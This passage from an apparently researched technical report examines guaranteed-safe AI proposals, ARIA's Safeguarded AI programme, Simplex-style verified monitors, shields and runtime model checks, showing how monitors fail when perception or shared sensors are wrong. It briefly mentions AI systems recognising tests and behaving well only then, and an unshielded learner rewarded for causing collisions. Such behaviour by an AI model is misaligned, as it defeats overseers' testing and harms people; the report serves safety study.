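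In small simulated worlds, the comparison test reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30% over 11,520 requests. Zhu and colleagues also tested the rule on language models that call software tools. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63% success alone and 51% when it always followed the world model's suggestions, but 92% when it followed only those that passed the test. These are good results for the decision rule, but they rely on estimated error bounds, so the success rates were measured and do not follow from the theorem.

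### Adding data support

A model's average error says little about actions that are rare in its training data. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, therefore combine model error with data support in a method called CURE. For a planner π and an alternative action b, their certificate is

Cert_b = (predicted gain of π over b) − ε̂ ‖α̂_b − α̂_π‖.

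Here ε̂ is the estimated model error. The weight α̂ is a planner's probability of taking an action divided by that action's estimated probability in the training data. If the planner always takes action a, and actions a and b have probabilities pₐ and p_b in the data, the distance between the weights is √(1/pₐ + 1/p_b).

Suppose ε̂ is 0.02. If each action makes up a quarter of the data, the distance is 2.8, and the certificate is positive if the predicted gain exceeds 0.06. If the planner's action makes up only 0.5% of the data and the alternative 50%, the distance is 14.2, and the predicted gain has to exceed 0.28. The predicted gain therefore has to be larger for actions that are rare in the data, where a search is most likely to find model errors that inflate it.

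The certificate comes from a proved bound on regret, the amount by which a planner falls short of the best available action. The bound holds for the true model error and the true weights, but Kim and colleagues estimate the error from validation clips and the weights from a fitted model of how the data arose. When they apply the certificate to a single scene, they still use ε̂, the error estimated from all the validation clips, so the certificate relies on the error in that scene being no larger. The single-scene test also leaves out alternatives with too little data, so the chosen action might be much worse than one of those.

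They tested the certificate on a simulated task in which a robot pushes blocks across a table. They scaled regret so that the best action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. The 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Video quality did not predict low regret. The 22% of decisions whose predicted video had the lowest error on a standard image measure had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others.

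In the same task, a longer search helped when data support was moderate but not when it was very low. With moderate support, scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 reduced one model's regret from 0.39 to 0.18. With very little support, the standard model's regret went from 0.75 to 0.77. The certificate passed 25% of decisions in the moderate case and 4% in the poor one, so few decisions passed where more searching did not help.

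Low average regret is weaker than a safety guarantee. If 94% of the certified decisions were perfect and 6% were no better than random, average regret would also be 0.06.

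## Do guaranteed safe AI proposals remove the dependence?

The world models in the previous section are used to evaluate what one robot is about to do, and none of them has been proved accurate. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a check that comes with a proof, for AI systems in general, including systems more capable than people. They argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance, because testers may miss serious failures and a system could recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Their scheme removes the need to trust the AI system that does the work, but it still requires trust in the world model.

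### World model, specification and verifier

The scheme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it does not.

Suppose an AI system plans the output of a region's power stations for the next hour. The world model describes how demand may change and how hot each power line gets under load. The specification allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that any line overheats. The operators use the plan only if the verifier finds a proof that it stays within this limit. Because the proof is about the plan, the AI system can be an enormous network that nobody understands.

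This resembles the way a proof checker can accept proofs from an unreliable language model, but the proofs are about different things. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can only relate a system's outputs to its inputs. Such a verifier could check that the plan never assigns a station more than its rated output, but not that no line overheats, because that also depends on the lines, the weather and the customers.

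Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong and want the guarantee to reflect this. In their simplest example, the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each of n steps. A plan that is provably safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and one step per minute, this comes to 94% over the hour, so the original limit of one in a million rises to about 6%. The formula is correct, but it needs a value for ε. The proof doesn't supply one, and testing can't practically confirm a very low one.

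The specification can also contain a learned part. One of the paper's options is a logical formula in which neural networks define some of the terms. "The car never comes within 2 metres of a pedestrian" would then apply only to what the network classifies as a pedestrian. If the network doesn't recognise people in wheelchairs as pedestrians, the car could hit one and still meet the specification. The paper suggests specifying safety for the whole system where possible. "The car hits nothing" needs no definition of a pedestrian, but a proof of it still needs a premise about how well the car detects obstacles.

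### Who vouches for the world model?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of the table below gives, for each, an error that would remain possible.

| Level | World model | Who or what vouches for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design | Nobody | Any of the assumptions |
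| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Tests of its predictions | Its predictions outside the tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models | A check that it gives enough credence to models written by people | A mechanism that those models lack |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps drafted with AI | Human experts who audit them fully | Anything the experts overlook |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | The proof and the evidence for physics | The facts about the particular case |
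| 5 | None; the requirement must hold in every possible world | Nobody has to | Nothing about the world, but few requirements qualify |

At levels 1 and 2, the world model is an uncertified learned component. The test at level 2 can detect something the generator has missed only if scientists already know it.

Level 3 replaces trust in a network with trust in the experts who audit a causal model. This is an improvement, because they can read the model and argue about each part. But auditing is a lot of work, and a model can look right and still be wrong, like Claude's formal model of Etcd in the opening section. Auditors of an epidemic model have no source code to compare it with, only data.

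A sound abstraction, at level 4, over-approximates the physical laws. Dalrymple and colleagues think current physics is accurate enough for this purpose within known limits, and they name the amount of computation required as a main obstacle. Even without that obstacle, the verifier would need facts about the particular case. The laws of friction are the same for dry asphalt and ice, but they don't determine which lies ahead of the braking car.

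Level 5 removes the dependence, but only for requirements that hold whatever the world is like. A designer can mix levels, for instance by modeling the machinery strictly and the people around it more loosely. The paper's sketch of a self-driving car also mixes levels, with experts writing some parts of the world model and the system learning others from data. A proof that uses all of those parts depends on all of them being adequate.

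### Costs and premises

Critics of the framework object that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the dangers people worry about involve cells, minds and economies. They argue that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body for years, and a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. Even a perfect simulator would need measurements of the starting state that nobody can make. Proving that an AI system doesn't manipulate its users would also require a useful and sound model of human psychology, which the critics doubt anyone can write down.

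Some of these objections are about how hard it is to produce models and proofs, and others are about whether the premises are true. AI that writes proofs has weakened the objections about difficulty relative to those about the premises.

| Objection | Concerns | Effect of AI-written proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs take experts years | Cost | Much weaker for software |
| Nobody can prove much about a very large network | Cost | Little, but the framework can check the network's output instead |
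| Nobody can measure the starting state | Premises | None |
| The model leaves out a mechanism | Premises | None |
| The specification permits something harmful | Premises | None |

The objection that proofs take too much work was strong in 2024. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, says the seL4 operating system kernel took about 27 person-years of effort for 9,300 lines of code. It also cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, on which ordinary language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. AI agents have since proved properties of widely used software libraries, as the opening section described, so the objection is now out of date for much software.

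Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make their premises true, but it can help indirectly by letting engineers use a more cautious model. Such a model allows more behaviour, so it is more likely to include what really happens, but it is also harder to reason about.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a written model to an unwritten one, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are good enough for a "high-assurance quantitative" guarantee, which is the paper's goal.

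Their other answer is that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, that would show that accurate world models are possible. This may be right, but an AI system with a harmful plan needs good predictions only for that plan, while a safety proof has to cover everything relevant that might go wrong. And if the accurate model is inside a network, it remains an uncertified learned component until someone finds a way to check it.

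### Models that allow more than will happen

Supporters of the framework reply that an over-approximation can be right without being exact. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a world model that contains a set of actions a person might take, without predicting which. The verifier would then have to prove the plan safe for all of them.

A simple case shows what this costs. A person stands beside the road and could be in the car's path t seconds after starting to move. The car travels at v metres a second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If it is at least v²/16 metres away when the person starts to move, it can stop in time. If it is less than vt metres away, it has passed before the person gets there. No dangerous distance is left between the two if v²/16 ≤ vt, which means

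v ≤ 16t.

(This ignores the car's length and reaction time.) Suppose the person is 1 metre from the car's path. If the model caps people's speed at 2 metres a second, t is half a second and the car may drive at up to 8 metres a second, or 29 kilometres an hour. If the cap is 4 metres a second, the car's limit falls to 4 metres a second. If the model sets no cap, t is zero and the car may not drive past anyone.

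So the car can only make progress if the model rules out some possibilities, and someone has to justify ruling them out. The assumption about running speed is at least simple, and engineers can test it. It is much harder to find a comparable limit on how a person might respond to an argument from a persuasive AI system.

A comment in an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes a similar point about software. If a cautious world model can't distinguish code with undiscovered security holes from safe code, the verifier will block all code. The approach therefore depends mostly on accurate prediction, and caution alone contributes little.

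Over-approximation partly answers the objection about viruses. Supporters propose checking only whether any protein that a virus encodes could help it enter a human cell, and refusing to make the sequence if one could. This requires a model of a small patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body. It would also block some useful gene therapies, since over-approximation usually rejects some safe cases. But the model has to include every way a virus can enter a cell, and the check ignores viruses that infect only crops or livestock. Replacing an impossible simulation with a difficult biological premise is progress, but biologists would still have to establish that premise.

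ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes a group of theory teams whose languages should make it possible to "soundly over approximate" many kinds of system. In such a language, an engineer can state that a value lies between 2 and 9, and a verifier can reason correctly from that range. Checking whether the real value lies within the range requires measurement.

### Narrow domains first

Supporters also want to start with problems where the science is strong. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for ARIA's programme of that name, lists criteria for early applications. Scientists should already understand the important parts of the problem, measurements should be feasible, and small differences in the starting state should not make the predictions unreliable. The difficulty should come mainly from the number of components. The plan's candidates include balancing electricity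 grids, managing supply chains and allocating capacity in mobile networks.

This is the strongest of the replies. Electrical engineers have used and corrected their equations for more than a century, and a guarantee based on them has premises about as good as those behind an ordinary substation. Even the human part is manageable, since the demand of a million households is far easier to predict than that of one. (The averaging works less well when they all react to the same event, such as the end of a televised match.)

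Critics complain that supporters point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but to advanced general-purpose AI to argue that they are necessary. This criticism is partly fair. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, an AI system that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments, would need a model of human physiology and of the environmental causes of disease. Nobody has such a model in a form that a verifier could rely on. Supporters concede that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify.

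A collection of narrow applications could still be valuable, because secure software and a stable grid would reduce the harm that an uncontrolled AI system, or a person using one, could do. But these applications would only protect against AI systems outside the scheme, without guaranteeing that those systems are safe.

### Watching for deviations

Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model while the system runs. If the two no longer match, a backup controller takes over. Under Dalrymple's plan, this backup would perform less well but have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. When a guarantee is conditional, a monitor can check whether the condition still holds. One critic's objection, that a real guarantee would not need a monitor, is therefore unfair to conditional guarantees. But using a monitor does make the assurance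 depend partly on the monitor.

The braking car shows two ways a perfect comparison can still fail to help. Its world model includes the premise that full braking slows the car by at least 8 metres per second every second. Suppose the road is icy and the true figure is 2. Nothing contradicts the model until the car brakes, about 30 metres from the obstacle. The monitor then detects the discrepancy almost at once, but the car needs 100 metres to stop on this surface, and it hits the obstacle at about 17 metres per second. The backup can't help either, because it relies on the same tyres. A short, hard test of the brakes 150 metres earlier would have revealed the ice in time, so engineers need to plan how to expose a false premise as well as how to respond to it.

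The other failure involves perception. Suppose the camera network places the obstacle 10 metres too far away in every image. Its estimates still fall by 2 metres from one image to the next, as the model predicts for a car at that speed, so the monitor finds no deviation even though the premise about perception is false. To detect the error, the monitor would need a second source of information, such as radar, whose errors have a different cause. Even when a monitor receives evidence of problems, it may still miss some of them, and the rate at which it does so becomes another premise.

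### A bound on harm from many hypotheses

A system can keep many world models instead of relying on one, and act cautiously until the data favour one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this approach, called Bayesian induction, as a way to avoid models that are confidently wrong in new situations. Yoshua Bengio, one of those colleagues, proposed with other co-authors in 2024 to use it to bound the probability that an action causes harm.

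1. List the hypotheses about the world, and give each hypothesis τ a prior weight w(τ), so that the weights add up to 1.
2. As data D arrive, update the weights by Bayes' rule. A hypothesis gains weight if it predicted the data better than the others did. The new weight is its posterior probability, P(τ | D).
3. Keep every hypothesis whose posterior is above a low cutoff.
4. For a proposed action a, find the highest probability of harm that any remaining hypothesis predicts. Block the action if this is too high.

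Let τ* be the true hypothesis and w* its prior weight. One form of the bound is

P(harm | a, τ*, D) ≤ max P(harm | a, τ, D),

where the maximum is over all hypotheses with P(τ | D) ≥ δw*. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every moment and for every action.

If the true hypothesis τ* is still on the list, the maximum includes its prediction, so the maximum can't be lower than that prediction. The maximum can be too low only if misleading data push the posterior of τ* below the cutoff. When τ* is true, the average of 1/P(τ* | D) over the data that might arrive never exceeds its starting value, 1/w*. A quantity that is never negative exceeds its average by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ, so the posterior is below δw* with probability at most δ. A stronger version of this inequality, due to the mathematician Jean Ville, gives the same bound on the probability that the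 posterior ever falls below δw*.

Suppose a car has three hypotheses about the road, and some data have already arrived:

| Road | Prior weight | Posterior probability | Chance of a crash if the car keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 97% | 0.01% |
| Wet | 9% | 2.95% | 1% |
| Icy | 1% | 0.05% | 60% |

Averaged over the three hypotheses, the chance of a crash is only 0.07%. But nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so the car uses the smallest prior weight on the list, 1%, in place of w*. With δ = 1%, the cutoff is 0.01%. The probability of ice is still above the cutoff, so the cautious bound is 60% and the car has to slow down. If further data reduce that probability below 0.01%, the bound falls to 1%.

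This has an advantage over the learned models in the previous section, where a planner could search for actions that the model wrongly rated as safe. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, the bound holds for all actions, so a planner cannot find an exception by searching.

The bound holds only if the true hypothesis has a prior weight, w*, above zero. If someone has spilled diesel on the road and no hypothesis describes that, w* is zero and there is no bound. The data may even make the car more and more confident in "wet", because it fits the data best of the three wrong hypotheses.

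An engineer can add more hypotheses so that the list is more likely to include the true one, but the weights have to add up to 1, so each gets less. If the true hypothesis started with a weight of one in a billion, the cutoff for δ = 1% is one in 100 billion. With a cutoff that low, a huge number of strange hypotheses may stay on the list for a long time. If every available action leads to disaster under at least one of them, the car may do nothing, which is the same problem as in the pedestrian example.

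In practice, Dalrymple and colleagues say, exact Bayesian induction is usually beyond any computer, so they suggest approximating the posterior with a neural network or by sampling. The approximation should approach the exact posterior with more computing, but at any given moment the network is an uncertified learned component. If it gives ice a probability of 0.005% instead of 0.05%, the car drops that hypothesis and reports a bound of 1% instead of 60%. A planner's search could then find such errors, so the advantage of the exact bound no longer holds.

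### Safeguarded AI in 2026

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, with a budget of £59 million, began as an attempt to build this framework. In his 2024 plan, Dalrymple called the combination of world model and verifier a gatekeeper. By the end of the programme, he wanted to show that an AI system could be both better and more robust than existing operations in at least one narrow domain. Teams of people would audit the mathematical models, which would serve as the "root of trust" for the system's certification.

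The programme has since dropped its machine learning strand. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. His leading candidate for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall.

*Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, moves the £18 million set aside for that strand to tools for modelling and verification. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes there that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Energy, transport and medical devices remain possible applications, but the initial focus is cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

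This is a sensible choice for anyone worried about premises. ARIA argues in its call that attacks made only by sending data to a system have a limited surface, which engineers can in principle describe completely. One of its example projects would control which devices may join a private network built with the encryption protocol WireGuard, and which may reach each other on it. The proof would show that only authorised devices can learn about or connect to a resource, even after the operator changes keys or revokes access. It would assume that WireGuard's encrypted tunnels work and that whoever issues the identities does so correctly. Those are substantial premises, but neither concerns the behaviour of a learned component, and other researchers have already verified parts of WireGuard.

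The call also excludes deception of staff, faulty configuration, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as secrets that leak through a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that attacks using only pure cybersecurity routes account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so other defences would have to prevent most of the losses even if the proofs were flawless.

For verified software, ARIA plans to test the premises by attacking them. It acknowledges in its call that a specification may be incomplete, that the description of possible attackers may omit real ones, and that trusted parts may fail in use. It plans for three to six teams to build and verify software in eight-week cycles. They build for six weeks, an independent team attacks the result for one week, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the findings. ARIA also requires the teams to publish their specifications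 and proofs, and will judge the teams partly on how clearly they state the remaining assumptions. A week without a successful attack is useful evidence, but it does not give a probability that a premise is false.

Human review is still the main way to check models of physical systems. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore developing tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions and present them to human auditors, as well as monitors that compare observations with the model. For fields such as climate science and macroeconomics, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, which would show that a model contains no contradictions but not that it is accurate.

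The call planned for the first cybersecurity projects to start in September 2026. In early December, the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still said the successful teams would be announced "in the coming months". Neither that page nor Ammann's plan reports a completed demonstration of a gatekeeper that controls a physical system. Both ARIA and Ammann cite as a precedent HACMS, an older American programme in which verified software protected real vehicles, including a helicopter, against expert attackers. HACMS did not test whether anyone can build a world model good enough to support a guarantee about what a capable AI system does in the physical world.

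## Can a verified monitor make up for an unverified system?

The gatekeeper in the guaranteed safe AI proposals is a version of an older idea from control engineering. A complicated system does the work, and a simple, verified monitor overrides it when it is about to do something unsafe. If the monitor can always override the complicated system, nobody needs to verify that system. But the monitor needs facts, such as whether there is an obstacle within 30 metres. If a neural network supplies those facts, the guarantee depends on that network.

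### The Simplex architecture

According to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes Simplex, an architecture that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. The high-performance controller normally runs the machine. The high-assurance controller is simple enough to verify and can keep the machine safe from any state in a known region. A decision module monitors the state and switches to the high-assurance controller before the machine leaves that region.

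The decision module only has to check whether the baseline controller could still keep the machine safe after a command, not whether the command is a good one. In the braking car, the advanced controller might be a large network that plans the whole drive, while the baseline controller only brakes. At 20 metres a second, the car needs 25 metres to stop and covers 2 metres between decisions, so the module has to switch to the baseline controller as soon as the distance falls to 27 metres. No mistake by the planning network can then cause a collision.

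Mehmood (2021) explains that the baseline controller and the decision module belong to the trusted computing base, the parts that must work for the guarantee to hold. Mehmood also presents Black-Box Simplex, a variant that guarantees safety even if the baseline controller is unverified. In this variant, the baseline controller supplies a sequence of commands, and the decision module keeps a sequence in reserve.

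Both versions still need sensor data. If the decision module relies on a camera network that places the obstacle 10 metres too far away, it switches too late and the car crashes, as in the opening section. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which Sha co-authored, addresses collision avoidance when obstacle detection is faulty. A designer can reduce the problem by giving the decision module its own simpler sensor, such as a radar that reports solid objects without classifying them. Engineers can analyse such a sensor more easily than a network, but they still have to establish what it misses.

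### A shield that works from images

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, which can involve millions of unsafe actions. A shield is a monitor that checks each action before the system carries it out and replaces the unsafe ones. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier methods with formal guarantees assumed access to the exact positions of all relevant objects, for example from a simulator's internal data. The paper's method, VSRL, instead has to find the objects in an image.

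They train an object detector on artificial scenes, which they make by pasting one picture of each relevant object onto a background. Separately, they use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove which actions are safe for given positions. In a simple case, a vehicle is at distance d from an obstacle and moves at speed v. It may choose the acceleration a for the next T seconds if

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv),

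where B is its braking rate and ε is a margin for perception error. Divided by 2B, the right-hand side is the distance the vehicle covers in those T seconds plus its braking distance afterwards. For the braking car at a constant 20 metres a second, a is 0, T is 0.1 and B is 8, so the condition becomes d > 27 + ε. With ε = 3, this is the 30-metre limit from the opening section.

During learning, the detector reports the positions and the monitor checks the proposed action. If the action fails the check, the shield picks a safe one at random.

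The safety theorem assumes that the detector places every relevant object within ε of its true position. It proves that every *detected* state is safe, so applying the result to the real objects requires the same assumption again. For a camera on a public road, that assumption is not mild, because it is the same unproved premise as the braking car's error bound, although Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems".

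The assumption also requires that the detector miss no objects. The detector lists an object only if it assigns a probability of at least 50% to some position in the image, and the monitor checks actions only against listed objects. An obstacle whose highest probability is 49% therefore places no restriction on the vehicle, and a larger ε would not change that.

Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with an unshielded version of the same learning algorithm on four simulated tasks. The figures are medians over at least four runs.

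| Task | Unsafe actions without the shield | Unsafe actions with VSRL |
|---|---|---|
| Collect some objects and avoid others | 7,500 | 0 |
| Follow another vehicle | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 |
| Clean up rubbish among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 |

In the clean-up task, hitting an obstacle produced new rubbish, and the system earned a reward for collecting it. This gave the unshielded learner an incentive to cause collisions, which the shield removed. These results are good evidence that a shield works when detection works, but weak evidence that a detector would meet the assumption elsewhere, because the scenes were visually simple and the objects had a constant size.

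### Does the world still fit the model?

A shield's proof also assumes that its model of the physics is right. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, developed monitors that check this while the system runs. A theorem prover takes a model with a safety proof and derives a condition on successive measurements. If the measurements satisfy the condition, the run fits the model and the safety proof applies to it. Otherwise, a fallback action takes over. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares these monitors with those in Simplex. ModelPlex monitors come with proofs of their own correctness and check compliance with the whole model as well as the safety of the control decisions.

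Mitsch and Platzer's example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds m litres and currently contains x. At least once every τ seconds, a controller sets the flow f, in litres per second. The controller may choose any inflow up to

f ≤ (m − x)/τ,

because the tank then cannot overfill before the next decision. The monitor checks that the chosen flow obeys this limit and that the next measured level is one that the model allows.

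Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, τ is 1 second and the sensor reads 9 litres when the tank contains 9.5. The controller may choose an inflow of 1 litre per second. A second later, half a litre has spilled, but the sensor reads 10 litres, as the model predicts. Both checks pass because the monitor received the same wrong number as the controller.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, extend the method to inexact sensors. They assume that a reading is never more than Δ from the true value and require the controller's choice to be safe for every true value within Δ of the reading. In the tank, an allowance of Δ = 0.5 litres would have limited the inflow to 0.5 litres per second, and nothing would have spilled.

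The extended monitor can also detect some sensor faults by combining readings over time. In one example, an aircraft measures the speed of another aircraft, and the model assumes that this speed is constant and that each reading is off by at most 0.1. Suppose the readings are 0.50, 0.58, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.75. A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings raises no alarm, because no two neighbours differ by more than 0.2. A monitor that keeps the history does raise one, because the first four readings put the true speed between 0.50 and 0.55, while the fifth puts it at 0.65 or more. No constant speed fits all five, so either the speed has changed or a reading is off by more than 0.1.

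However, neither monitor raises an alarm if all the readings are 0.3 too low, just as with the camera's constant 10-metre error in the previous section. The theorem excludes this case by assuming "non-faulty sensors". According to a footnote, sensor fusion, which combines several sensors, is supposed to make that assumption true. For a camera network, Δ is again an error bound that nobody has proved.

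The guarantee that the fallback keeps the system safe also depends on an assumption. In Mitsch and Platzer's 2016 paper, the real system's deviation from the model must be bounded. Without that bound, the monitor can still detect deviations when it takes a measurement, but the fallback is only a best effort.

### A monitor that may be perfect

Engineers can't work out how much a good monitor reduces the risk by simply multiplying its failure rate by the main system's, because the two may fail together, as redundant sensors can. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case in which a different multiplication is valid.

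Their work grew out of the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of two channels can shut the reactor down. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody claimed it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, and an assessor might believe it has no design faults at all.

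Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it would never fail in a critical way, however long it operated. Let p_A be the probability that the main channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

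The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether B is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next, so learning that B contains a fault does not change the chance that A fails on a given demand. With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵.

The main channel, A, fails about once in 1,000 demands, while p_B is the probability that B is imperfect. An assessor who gives p_B as 1% is 99% sure that B will catch every failure of A. If B is imperfect, the proof allows it to miss all of them, and every system built to that design could then fail about once in 1,000 demands.

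Assessors also have to estimate p_A and p_B, and a shared misunderstanding of the requirements could make both estimates too low. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for causes common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which matches a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for such claims. The total in their example is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and a better monitor could at most halve it.

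### What changes when a classifier feeds the monitor

Suppose a car's planning system mishandles one dangerous obstacle in 1,000. A verified monitor can apply the brakes, but it gets its information from an obstacle detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000. The monitor and its detector together form channel B. Since this channel is known to miss some obstacles, the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and the bound becomes

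10⁻³ × 1 = 10⁻³.

This is the failure rate of the planning system alone, so the theorem no longer shows any benefit from the monitor. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a single failure in testing rules out the claim of perfection, and engineers must then replace the whole channel.

The monitor probably still helps, but engineers can't say how much without knowing how often the planner and the detector fail together. The table assumes that some share of the planner's failures comes from a camera fault that also blinds the detector, and that the detector otherwise misses one obstacle in 1,000, independently of the planner's failures.

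| Share of the planner's failures caused by a shared camera fault | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

A proof about the monitor's code doesn't change these figures, because they already assume the code is flawless. The last row would stay the same even if the detector never missed an obstacle in a clear image.

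Littlewood and Rushby's model of monitored aircraft systems puts shared parts into a separate term. The rate of undetected failures is at most

M + F_A × p_B,

where F_A is the main system's failure rate without the shared parts, and M is the rate of failures due to those parts, such as common sensors. They expect good design to make M small. This is plausible for a fuel gauge, which engineers can duplicate and test. If the shared part is a camera with a perception network, M may be the largest term, and verifying the monitor reduces only the other one.

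They also reject extending the claim of perfection to the property that a monitor checks. A property such as "the fuel level is low" stands in for the event that matters and may match it better in some situations than in others, so its accuracy is a matter of reliability. The same applies to a classifier's output that the road is clear.

An incident with an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows how a shared fault can disable a working monitor. Two engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels and could generate a warning, but the warning computer ignored that unit unless both main fuel computers had failed. A fuel computer that could no longer send commands to the pumps did not count as failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which would have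 revealed the problem much earlier.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later considered a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. They still describe the original product bound as a result for special cases in which the second channel is simple enough that it might be perfect. A camera network with millions of parameters is too complex to meet that condition.

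### Shields for uncertain perception

A monitor with imperfect information can still allow for uncertainty. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) starts with an ordinary shield for a system that always knows its state. For each state and action, a model checker computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a few steps if the system takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if this probability is at most λ.

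They then apply conformal prediction to the perception network, so that it returns a set of possible states instead of one. The set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α. The conformal shield allows an action only if the ordinary shield would allow it in every state in the set. Suppose an image leaves it unclear whether an aircraft is on the centre line or to the right of it. If a right turn is acceptable on the centre line but not to the right of it, the shield blocks the turn.

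The coverage figure 1 − α holds if new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Scarbro and colleagues want to show that, with probability 1 − α, each permitted action carries a risk of at most λ, provided that perception is perfect from then on, but they leave the proof to future work. This is hard to prove because the calibration data come from an unshielded system that acts at random, whereas the shield changes which states the aircraft visits and therefore which images it records.

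What they do prove applies only to perfect perception. If the initial state is safe and the shield always leaves at least one action available, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting they tested, the bound is 41% for 5 steps and 96% for 30. It is true but almost uninformative for a run of 30 steps, even before accounting for perception errors.

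The evidence for the conformal shield comes from a simulation. Scarbro and colleagues collected 5,500 camera images from a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for a taxiing aircraft. They trained a network to recognise 15 combinations of position and heading, measured its errors on test images, and used a model checker to compute outcomes over up to 30 steps. The conformal shield generally lowered the probability of failure compared with an ordinary shield that trusted a single estimate.

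Part of this improvement came from the aircraft stopping. When the set of possible states is large, there may be no action acceptable in all of them, and the model then counts the aircraft as stuck. With 95% coverage, the conformal shield increased the probability of completing the run. With 99% or 99.5%, the aircraft got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield. A stuck aircraft on a taxiway can wait for a person, but a car on a motorway needs a safe way to stop, and the model doesn't include one.

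### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Conformal coverage can fail when new images differ from the calibration images, so engineers may add another monitor, an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how much each input differs from the training data. If the score exceeds a threshold, a fallback takes over. Many detectors compute the score from the perception network itself or from several networks trained on the same data, so these monitors are learned components too.

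A safety guarantee requires the detector to flag the inputs on which perception makes dangerous errors, and these inputs are not always unfamiliar. Suppose 60% of a network's dangerous errors occur on unfamiliar images and 40% on familiar-looking ones. Suppose also that the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 1% of familiar-looking ones, whether or not perception is wrong about them. It flags 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 1%, or about 57%, of the dangerous errors. A developer could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 95%, although the detector would miss about 43% of the dangerous errors.

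At ten images a second, the same detector would also interrupt a car on familiar roads about six times a minute. Raising the threshold reduces the interruptions but lets more errors through.

Uncertainty scores predicted error poorly in two experiments from earlier sections. Yun and Azizan's scores were much better at detecting unfamiliar laser scans than at predicting the size of the network's errors, and a filter that relied on disagreement between networks failed in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone.

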